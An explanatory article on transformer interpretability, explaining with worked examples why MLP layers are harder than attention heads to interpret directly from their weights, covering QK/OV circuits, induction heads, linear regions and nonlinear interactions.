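# Why the MLP layers of transformers are harder to read from their weights than attention

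## What does it mean to read a layer from its weights?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. A transformer consists mostly of large matrices of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how the weights produce the model's behaviour. Of the two kinds of layer in a transformer, MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers have proved much harder to read than attention layers, even though their formula is shorter. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and researchers can multiply their weights together to reduce much of this computation to matrices that link inputs to outputs. MLP layers work on each word separately.

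### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector starts the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and one layer can affect another only through it.

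Layers come in pairs, and a pair makes up one transformer block:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last block, an "unembedding" matrix turns each token's vector into one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the vector, so the final vector equals the original plus everything the layers have added. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. Real transformers also normalise the vector before each layer reads it. For any one input, most of that step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices and the rest is multiplication by a single number, so researchers usually leave it out of their formulas. They often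 leave out the constant terms, called biases, too.

The standard MLP layer is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the vector of one token. W_in turns x into a longer list, typically four times as long. The function σ then changes each number in the list separately, which is why people call it an elementwise nonlinearity. The numbers that come out of σ are the neurons, and W_out turns them back into a vector of the original length. One can also write the layer neuron by neuron:

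MLP(x) = σ(r₁ · x) w₁ + σ(r₂ · x) w₂ + …

Neuron i reads from the stream with the vector rᵢ, a row of W_in, and writes the vector wᵢ, a column of W_out. How strongly x aligns with rᵢ determines how much of wᵢ the layer adds.

Three choices of σ are common. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU(z) is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. At z = 1, ReLU gives 1, GELU about 0.84, and SiLU about 0.73. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16, and SiLU about −0.27.

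Many current models use a gated MLP instead:

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists. Each neuron now has two reading vectors, one from W_gate and one from W_up, and its value is σ of the first reading times the second reading. When σ is SiLU, this is SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama 3 uses.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. For each token t, a head computes a query q_t = W_Q x_t, a key k_t = W_K x_t and a value v_t = W_V x_t. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries. The head then scores every pair of tokens and mixes the values accordingly:

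A_ts = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √d_head)

output_t = W_O (A_t1 v_1 + A_t2 v_2 + …)

d_head is the number of entries in the query vector. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so token t's attention weights on itself and the tokens before it add up to 1.

### Weights and activations

To read a layer from its weights, a researcher studies its matrices without running any text through the model. If this works, the finding is a claim about every input, because the matrices don't change with the input. A researcher can instead read from activations, which are the vectors, attention patterns and neuron values that the model computes for a given text. This involves collecting activations over many texts and looking for regularities, such as a neuron that is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Such a finding covers only the texts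 that the researcher ran. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), in which language models have to work from the weights of networks they cannot run, compares this task to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

For example, suppose a neuron has the value ReLU(a + b − 10), where a and b measure two properties of the input. A researcher runs a million texts, and a + b never goes above 8. From the activations alone, the researcher would conclude that the neuron is dead and could be deleted. But the weights show that it switches on when a + b exceeds 10, so anyone who knows what a and b stand for can construct a text that activates it.

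People worried about hidden behaviour want to read weights because doing so doesn't require choosing inputs. A model with a backdoor acts normally until it meets a trigger that only the attacker knows, and *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that activation methods cannot detect such behaviour unless someone already knows which inputs to try. Barez and colleagues make a related argument about behavioural tests, which can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. They conclude that a safety guarantee that has to hold beyond the tested inputs needs evidence about the mechanism. Their argument is for mechanistic methods in general, but methods that rely on activations keep part of the problem because someone still has to choose the inputs. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) add in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that a dataset can bias the result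 and that running a large one is expensive.

The other reason to read a layer from its weights is to edit it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that activation methods typically fit a simpler function to the activations, and that this function has a different form from the network's own. An engineer who wants to change the model must change its parameters, and the simpler function offers little guidance on which ones. *Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind most of that work, describes the sort of edit that weight-reading should make routine. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the team found a piece of a weight matrix that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". They changed the piece to write the output direction for the letter "o". With no further training, the model then predicted a shocked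 face for every emoticon. The researchers knew what the change would do before they made it, though this is one edit in one small model, and Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning still performs somewhat better.

Because the weights cover every input, they also cover combinations that never come up in real text, and a large number in a matrix may connect two things that are never active together. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, warn that weights alone can mislead when a unit responds to context and not to particular tokens. Their method derives candidate descriptions from the weights, then runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those that activate the unit. The two ways of reading therefore often mix in practice, though their goals differ. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, contrast explaining why a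 model did what it did on one specific example with a "global" analysis that supports reasoning about the model more broadly, and the global kind needs the weights.

The weights describe the model completely, since they determine its response to every possible text. But this description is of little use by itself, because a single entry of W_in gives only the strength of the connection between, say, coordinate 212 of the residual stream and neuron 3,071. Reading the layer requires knowing what the coordinate and the neuron each represent, and having a description short enough for a person to reason with.

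### Features, bases and virtual weights

Researchers would like to find features at the ends. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space, given by a vector f, and that the dot product f · x with the activation vector x measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as a geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. They judge that the evidence supports directions for some concepts and is against them for others. Most of the algebra still assumes directions, because it is easy to work out what a matrix does to them.

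Whether a feature should line up with a single coordinate depends on the part of the model. In the residual stream, it has no reason to. Suppose we rotate every vector in the stream, replacing x by Rx for a rotation matrix R, and adjust the MLP matrices to match, replacing W_in by W_in Rᵀ and W_out by R W_out. Rᵀ undoes R, so (W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x, and every neuron receives the same input as before. If we also adjust the attention matrices, the embedding and the unembedding to match, the model behaves identically even though every coordinate of the stream has changed, so no individual coordinate has a meaning of its own.

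The same trick fails between W_in and W_out, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, one cannot rotate the neurons and compensate elsewhere. Researchers call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture singles out. This makes a feature somewhat more likely to align with a single neuron but does not guarantee it, and in practice many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

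The residual stream may lack meaningful coordinates, but one can get rid of them by multiplying. Elhage and colleagues call the result virtual weights: the output matrix of an earlier layer times the input matrix of a later one, which gives the direct connection between the two. Imagine a stream with only two coordinates. In an early MLP layer, neuron A writes the vector (1, 2) and neuron B writes (0, 1). In a later layer, neuron C reads with the vector (2, −1) and neuron D with (1, 1). In matrix form, W_in of the later layer has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), W_out of the earlier layer has the columns (1, 2) and (0, 1), and their product is

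| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| **to C** | 0 | −1 |
| **to D** | 3 | 1 |

Each unit of activity in A adds 3 to the input of D. A has no direct effect on C, even though A writes to both coordinates and C reads from both, because the two contributions, 2 × 1 and −1 × 2, cancel. This cancellation can't be seen by looking at the coordinates one at a time. The table also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating the stream leaves all four numbers unchanged.

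The input D receives from A on a given token is the virtual weight times A's activity on that token. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use the same split for transcoders, which are more readable stand-ins trained to imitate an MLP layer. They call the virtual weight input-invariant and the activity input-dependent, and only the first comes from the weights. The product in the table starts after the earlier layer's nonlinearity and stops before the later layer's, so it describes the wiring between two MLP layers but not what happens inside either.

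### The models without MLPs

Elhage and colleagues based their 2021 article on products of this kind. They analyzed models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. They acknowledged that leaving out the MLPs was a drastic simplification. One reason for the omission was that attention heads posed new problems, which were easier to study in isolation. The other was that they had had "much less success" with MLP layers, which they called a major weakness of their work.

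It left out most of the model. In the standard design of the time, with a residual stream of width d, the query, key, value and output matrices of all the heads together hold 4d² parameters. W_in and W_out hold 4d² each, so the MLP has 8d² of the block's 12d² parameters, or two thirds. The share varies in newer designs, since a gated MLP has a third matrix and some models have many MLPs in parallel in each block. Elhage and colleagues thought the omission was more serious than this fraction suggests, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers and can't be fully understood without understanding the MLPs too.

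MLP layers are surprisingly hard to read, given three of their properties. Unlike queries, keys and values, MLP neurons have a privileged basis. They also outnumber the coordinates of the residual stream four to one, which should leave room for each neuron to specialise. And an MLP layer handles one token at a time, so it doesn't move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues listed the first two properties as grounds for optimism, but reported that it was hard even to form hypotheses about the neurons. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

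They gave two explanations. The first was that the GELU nonlinearity prevented them from multiplying through an MLP layer as they had done with attention. The second was superposition, the idea that a model packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) still called a mechanistic understanding of MLP computation elusive, and blamed elementwise nonlinearities in particular. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the field had learned a good deal about what networks represent but little about how parameters and nonlinearities compute with those representations. But the presence of a nonlinearity cannot by itself explain the difference between the two kinds of layer, because every attention head contains a softmax, which is also nonlinear.

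## How much of an attention head can be read from its weights?

The softmax in an attention head acts only on the scores that determine where the head attends, not on the content the head moves between tokens. The head's four weight matrices therefore reduce to two products, which researchers can compute without running any text.

### Four matrices become two

The output of a head at token t is W_O (A_t1 v_1 + A_t2 v_2 + …), where v_s = W_V x_s. Each attention weight A_ts is a single number, so it can move in front of the matrices:

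output_t = A_t1 W_O W_V x_1 + A_t2 W_O W_V x_2 + …

W_O and W_V now appear only as the product W_OV = W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

where x holds the vectors of all the tokens. The sign ⊗ means that A mixes the vectors across tokens, while W_O W_V transforms each vector by itself.

The same substitution works for the scores:

q_t · k_s = (W_Q x_t)ᵀ (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

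With the constant 1/√d_head folded into the weights, the head's attention pattern is A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x). W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Researchers call W_QK the QK circuit, which determines how much one token attends to another, and W_OV the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

The head's output depends on the four separate matrices only through these two products. If we double every entry of W_Q and halve every entry of W_K, all the queries and keys change but every score stays the same. More generally, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) points out that we can replace W_K by M W_K and W_Q by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q for any invertible matrix M without changing the scores, because M cancels in the product. So the individual coordinates of queries and keys have no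 meaning of their own, and the same argument applies to values.

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either token's vector when the other is held fixed. Suppose the attending token's vector is a₁ + a₂ and the attended token's vector is b₁ + b₂. Then the score is exactly

a₁ᵀ W_QK b₁ + a₁ᵀ W_QK b₂ + a₂ᵀ W_QK b₁ + a₂ᵀ W_QK b₂

Each term pairs one part of the first vector with one part of the second, and its size doesn't depend on the other parts. A researcher who knows what the parts represent can therefore list the pairs that make a head attend to a given position.

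The path that carries the content is even simpler. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model twice, saving the attention patterns on the first run and forcing the same patterns on the second. The attention pattern A is then constant, so the head's output is a linear function of its input. In a model with only attention layers, the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

### Tables of words

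W_QK and W_OV link coordinates of the residual stream, which mean nothing by themselves. In a one-layer model without an MLP, we can attach words to both ends. Let e_t be a list with a 1 for the token at position t and a 0 for every other entry in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E turns this list into the token's starting vector, x_t = W_E e_t. With W_U as the unembedding matrix, the logits are

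logits_t = W_U W_E e_t + (for each head) the sum over s of A_ts W_U W_OV W_E e_s

Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The first term, the direct path, skips the attention heads. Because it depends on the current token alone, it can represent only which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each head adds one more term to the logits, and two tables describe that term. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score between every pair of words. W_U W_OV W_E gives the change in every word's logit when the head attends fully to a given word. Both tables have a row and a column for each word in the vocabulary.

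Imagine a model with a vocabulary of three words, "Rome", "Paris" and "in", and a single head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers:

| word | query | key | value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rome** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paris** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **in** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit of value adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and subtracts 2 from the logit of "Paris". Multiplying queries by keys gives the QK table:

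| | attended: Rome | attended: Paris | attended: in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from Rome** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **from Paris** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **from in** | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Multiplying the values by their effect on the logits gives the OV table:

| | attended: Rome | attended: Paris | attended: in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **logit of Rome** | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **logit of Paris** | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **logit of in** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

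According to the tables, "in" attends to earlier city names, and the head then makes the model more likely to repeat the city. Suppose the direct path after "in" gives logits of 1 for each city and −1 for a second "in", so each city has a probability of about 47%. In the text "Rome in", the scores from "in" are 3 for "Rome" and 0 for itself, and softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The head adds 0.95 × 2 ≈ 1.9 to the logit of "Rome" and subtracts 1.9 from that of "Paris", which raises the probability of "Rome" to about 96%.

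### Skip-trigrams and copying

Elhage and colleagues computed such tables for one-layer models trained on real text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they searched for the largest entries. These formed patterns they call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier word, the current word, and a next word that the pair makes more likely. For example, "Israel" followed later by the token "K" makes "nes" more likely, which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

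The tables also show why a head makes a certain type of mistake. One head may make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Its QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". But no entry links all three words, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind, though they say they picked slightly more interesting examples for publication. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

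Many of the largest entries involved copying, where attending to a word raises that word's logit. The team used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading billions of entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of the OV table M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. In the three-word example, v = (1, −1, 0) gives Mv = (4, −4, 0), so λ = 4. A positive eigenvalue means that a weighted combination of words raises the logits of the same combination. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, so a strong lean towards positive ones is unlikely to be an accident. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

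The test is good evidence but not proof. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show only that words raise their own logits on average. For example, the two-word table with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the second word lowers that word's logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues also inspected the tables directly, and their findings agreed with the test.

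Researchers have since used the method on other models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses it to identify a copying head in a model with one layer and two heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies heads that check whether two things agree, such as "banana" and "yellow", in Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive for heads that attend when the two match and negative for heads that attend when they clash.

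### Induction heads

With two attention layers, a head can read what an earlier head wrote. The earlier output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. The small two-layer models they examined used composition mainly to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

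Predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" when "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in the text takes two heads. At the position of the earlier "Dursley", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds information about "Mrs" to Dursley's vector. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in the second layer compares it with the keys of earlier tokens. The key at "Dursley" now reflects that "Mrs" came before it, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the output.

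The weights show this as one extra term. If the earlier head attends entirely to the previous token, the vector at position s becomes x_s + W_OV x_(s−1). The later head's score from token t is then

x_tᵀ W_QK x_s + x_tᵀ W_QK W_OV x_(s−1)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. The second term compares the current token with the token before position s. With words attached to both ends, its table is W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E. A head that performs induction needs mostly positive eigenvalues in this table, to match identical tokens, and in its own OV table, to copy. All the induction heads in the two-layer model had both. They also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics cannot help.

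The team had found these heads by measuring composition, but their measurement contained an error. They measured how strongly a later head reads from an earlier one through its keys by dividing the size of W_QK W_OV by the product of the sizes of W_QK and W_OV. They first reported that only one head in this model's first layer composed significantly with the second layer. But their software had reordered the matrices to save time, which preserves eigenvalues but not this measure of size. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head remains, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore has more composition than the article first claimed, but the basic account of induction still holds.

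Later work found the same division between QK and OV circuits in other models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. In these models too, the QK circuits of induction heads match on what first-layer heads wrote about neighbouring tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and makes another line break more likely. Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound, while its OV circuit copies, as in an ordinary induction head. To see this, however, the team had to choose a text and use learned features instead of words to describe the tokens the head attends from and to.

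### What the two matrices leave open

The attention pattern A depends on the whole text, because softmax divides attention among the words according to their scores. On the text "Rome Paris in", the three-word model's scores from "in" are 3, 3 and 0. The score for "Rome" is the same as before, but its attention weight falls from 0.95 to 0.49. "Paris" gets the same weight, and the effects of the two cities cancel exactly. The tables are enough to calculate this, but no single entry gives the effect of "Rome" across all texts.

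In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) measured how well rules similar to skip-trigrams describe attention in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The rules link features before each head to features after it. The team found these features with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned parts. About 100 rules described most features well, but the fit was worse in later layers. In the first layer, more than a quarter of features also involved absence rules, in which an extra word draws attention away and suppresses the feature. There were also a few counting rules, in which the outcome depends on which of two patterns is more frequent. Researchers who look only at texts that activate a feature easily miss such rules. Choosing rules with the help of a small set of texts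 recovered more of a feature's activity with fewer rules than using weights alone, but it produced more false positives.

Position complicates the QK circuit too. Many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text. The score becomes x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K x_s, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the head has a different QK matrix for each distance. The weights still determine all of these matrices. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, show that one can move the rotation and any bias terms into the token vectors and keep a single matrix per head. The OV circuit stays one fixed matrix, as *RoVE* (2026) notes.

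Bento gets information from the rotation by splitting the QK matrix into a part that does not depend on position and a part that changes with distance, then computing the ratio of the second part's size to the first's. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low ratio tended to be induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model had ratios in the lowest 7% to 30%. Calculating the ratio requires no text, but a low ratio alone does not show that a head performs induction.

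Layer normalisation causes a smaller problem. It scales each vector by an amount that depends on the input, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers.

Depth is a more serious obstacle. With the attention patterns fixed, each path to the output can pass through one head or none in each layer. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, and twelve layers give 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through two heads in succession contributed little to their two-layer model's predictions, but expected such paths to matter more in larger models. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the residual stream with learned features at every layer, so no path they trace runs through more than one head. In an ordinary transformer, the products of attention matrices also miss every path that passes through an MLP layer.

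A head can also have more than one behaviour. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, links pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to another. The team tried each year and found that the head attended strongly between the two halves only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Conversely, several heads can share a behaviour. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads, perhaps because later heads compensate for earlier ones. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of simpler heads to imitate the attention layers of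 two models. About a quarter of these simpler heads drew on several original heads. One of them, which repeats the word "you", drew almost equally on two.

But both of those heads perform induction alone, so a researcher could still recognise the behaviour in either one. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are visible only in several heads together, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Methods that split the weights into parts may help find one, since Goodfire reports a previous-token mechanism made of query and key pieces that span several heads.

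### The advantage over MLP layers

Linearity alone doesn't make attention readable. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV circuit the opaque half of a head, because nothing makes the coordinates of a value vector match anything a person could name. The two-matrix form helps only when researchers can attach words or features to its ends, and they can do this for an MLP layer too. In a one-layer model, W_in W_E shows how much each word raises or lowers each neuron's input, and W_U W_out shows how each neuron changes the logits.

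An attention head has a fixed table, W_U W_OV W_E, that maps input words to output words, and the softmax only sets how much of each column to use. An MLP layer has no such table because the nonlinearity σ comes between W_in and W_out. It also has more parts to read. In a model whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, a layer of 12 heads gives 24 matrices to read, while a standard MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

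An MLP neuron is simpler than an attention head in one respect, because it writes in a single direction while a head can write in 64 or more. Franco and colleagues broke the QK matrices into separate directions and traced which ones caused a head to attend to a particular token. They found descriptions that beat chance for 63% of the traced signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Luger and colleagues write that transcoders are fairly readable substitutes for MLP layers, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent for attention. So attention is easier to read from the original weights, but methods that learn a substitute from activations have so far worked better for MLP layers.

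## What does the nonlinearity inside an MLP prevent?

Without σ, an MLP layer would be easier to read than an attention head. It would multiply its input by a single matrix, W_out W_in, and researchers could interpret that matrix's inputs and outputs as words or features, as they do with W_OV. With σ between W_in and W_out, no fixed matrix gives the layer's output for every input.

A layer with one input and two neurons shows why the product of W_in and W_out doesn't describe what an MLP layer does. The neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the layer adds them. One of the two is on for every x except 0, and the layer outputs |x|. W_in has the entries 1 and −1, and W_out has the entries 1 and 1, so their product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which would mean that the layer outputs 0 for every x. No other fixed number can replace the layer either, because multiplying 2 and −2 by the same number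 gives opposite results, while the layer outputs 2 for both.

### Many matrices instead of one

ReLU acts as a switch on each neuron, so we can write a ReLU layer as

MLP(x) = W_out D(x) W_in x

where D(x), in the notation of *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For any one setting of the switches, W_out D W_in is an ordinary matrix. In the two-neuron example it is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the layer consists of two linear pieces.

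A layer with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ switch patterns, but usually not all of them can occur. Each neuron switches at a flat boundary in the space of inputs, and three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, not eight. In general, as Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) explain in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, n neurons that read a vector of d entries produce at most

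C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For a layer of 3,072 neurons and a residual stream of 768 coordinates, this is a number with 749 digits. It isn't just a worst case either. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that nearly all choices of weights and biases give a one-layer network the same number of regions (the surprise in the title is about deeper networks). Serra and colleagues also managed to count the regions of some trained networks exactly, but those had 22 hidden neurons.

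Nobody could read that many matrices, and a model trained on ten trillion tokens has used at most ten trillion of them in any one layer. But W_out D(x) W_in is the sum of wᵢ rᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on, so all the matrices are built from the same 3,072 terms, and crossing one boundary adds or removes one term. The hard part is knowing which neurons come on together, and for what kinds of input.

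### The polytope view

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed starting interpretation from the regions. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the network is exactly linear inside it. Researchers usually describe activations in terms of directions, but a direction is only guaranteed to have the same effect within a single region. To show this, the team took the activations that a photo of a cougar produced in a hidden layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and multiplied them all by the same number. This didn't change their direction, but the network now classified the photo as a cheetah. In a fully linear network, the ranking of the classes would have stayed the same.

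A single polytope is far too small to be a useful unit, so the team suggested that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes. They tested three predictions.

The first prediction was that small regions should have one meaning even where directions have several. The test in GPT-2 small grouped tokens by which neurons were on, ignoring how active each neuron was. Some groups were easy to name, such as one containing "http" and "https" and another containing different words for the patients in a medical trial. The second prediction was that a network should place more boundaries between inputs of different kinds. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

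The third prediction, that dense boundaries mark where a direction stops meaning the same thing, was only partly correct. Shrinking an activation vector took it through a dense shell of boundaries, but enlarging it changed the predicted class in places with few boundaries. Black and colleagues also found many directions in both models that kept one meaning across regions, which weakens the case for giving up on directions. They were unsure whether the benefits of their view outweighed its drawbacks. It describes a ReLU network exactly, but they had no way to turn the regions into features that a person could understand one at a time.

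### A neuron that computes AND

Even a single neuron's weights can fail to show how it combines two inputs. Suppose each input is 1 if some property is present and 0 if it is absent. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is then on only when both properties are present, so it computes AND. But its row of W_in is (1, 1), which has a weight for each input and none for the pair. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has the same row, yet it adds its inputs. The product x₁ · x₂ also computes AND, with a single coefficient for the pair.

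| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁ · x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The last two rows show that the first neuron computes AND only for certain inputs. If x₁ can reach 3, it can turn the neuron on by itself, whereas the product is zero unless both inputs are nonzero, however large either one is. So to call the first neuron an AND gate, a researcher needs to know its bias and the range of its inputs as well as its weights.

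### Interactions beyond pairs

A third input makes the difference larger. When the inputs are 0 or 1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

The last term means that the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ depends on x₃. When x₃ is absent, the neuron activates only if both x₁ and x₂ are present, and when x₃ is present, the neuron outputs their sum. With more inputs of the same kind, the formula has one term for every group of two or more inputs, so 20 weights and a bias produce 1,048,555 terms. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, calls such interactions "all-to-all" and contrasts them with layers built from products, where each output is a sum over pairs.

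The neuron is simpler than its number of terms suggests, since "count the properties that are present and subtract 1" describes it completely. But this rule works only for the neuron as a whole. A researcher can split attention scores into pairs and study them one at a time, but can't do this with a ReLU neuron. When thousands of neurons with unequal weights add their outputs together, there may be no short rule for the total.

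Smooth nonlinearities have the same problem. Around 0, GELU has the series

GELU(z) = 0.5z + 0.399z² − 0.066z⁴ + 0.010z⁶ − …

If z = a + b, the z² term in GELU's Taylor series contributes 0.798ab, a pairwise interaction like the one in a product. If z = a + b + c + d, the z⁴ term also contributes about −1.6abcd. Dropping the terms above z² works fairly well near 0 but fails for larger z. At z = 1, the first two terms give 0.90, and the true value is 0.84. At z = 3, they give 5.09, and adding the z⁴ term gives −0.30, but the true value is 3.00.

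The squared term also lets a GELU layer multiply. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that four GELU neurons can approximate the product of two numbers. One way is to give them the inputs a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a, then add the first two outputs and subtract the last two. The linear terms cancel and leave about 3.19ab, which the output weights can rescale to ab. For a = b = 1, the rescaled result is 0.60 instead of 1, but making the input weights ten times smaller and the output weights a hundred times larger changes it to 0.993. *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) proves bounds on the error of such constructions. No single neuron here computes the product, and multiplying W_out by W_in again gives zero.

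A common way to measure the interaction between two inputs is to differentiate the output with respect to both, but this doesn't help with ReLU. For the AND neuron, the derivative is 0 everywhere except at the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it doesn't exist. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) avoids this by replacing ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus when it computes the explanation, so the result describes a slightly different network.

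In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP, given its weights and an assumed bell-shaped distribution of inputs. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits, quadratic polynomials, which contain only terms in single inputs and pairs of inputs, explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear fit also mattered, since removing its four most important directions from the images reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%.

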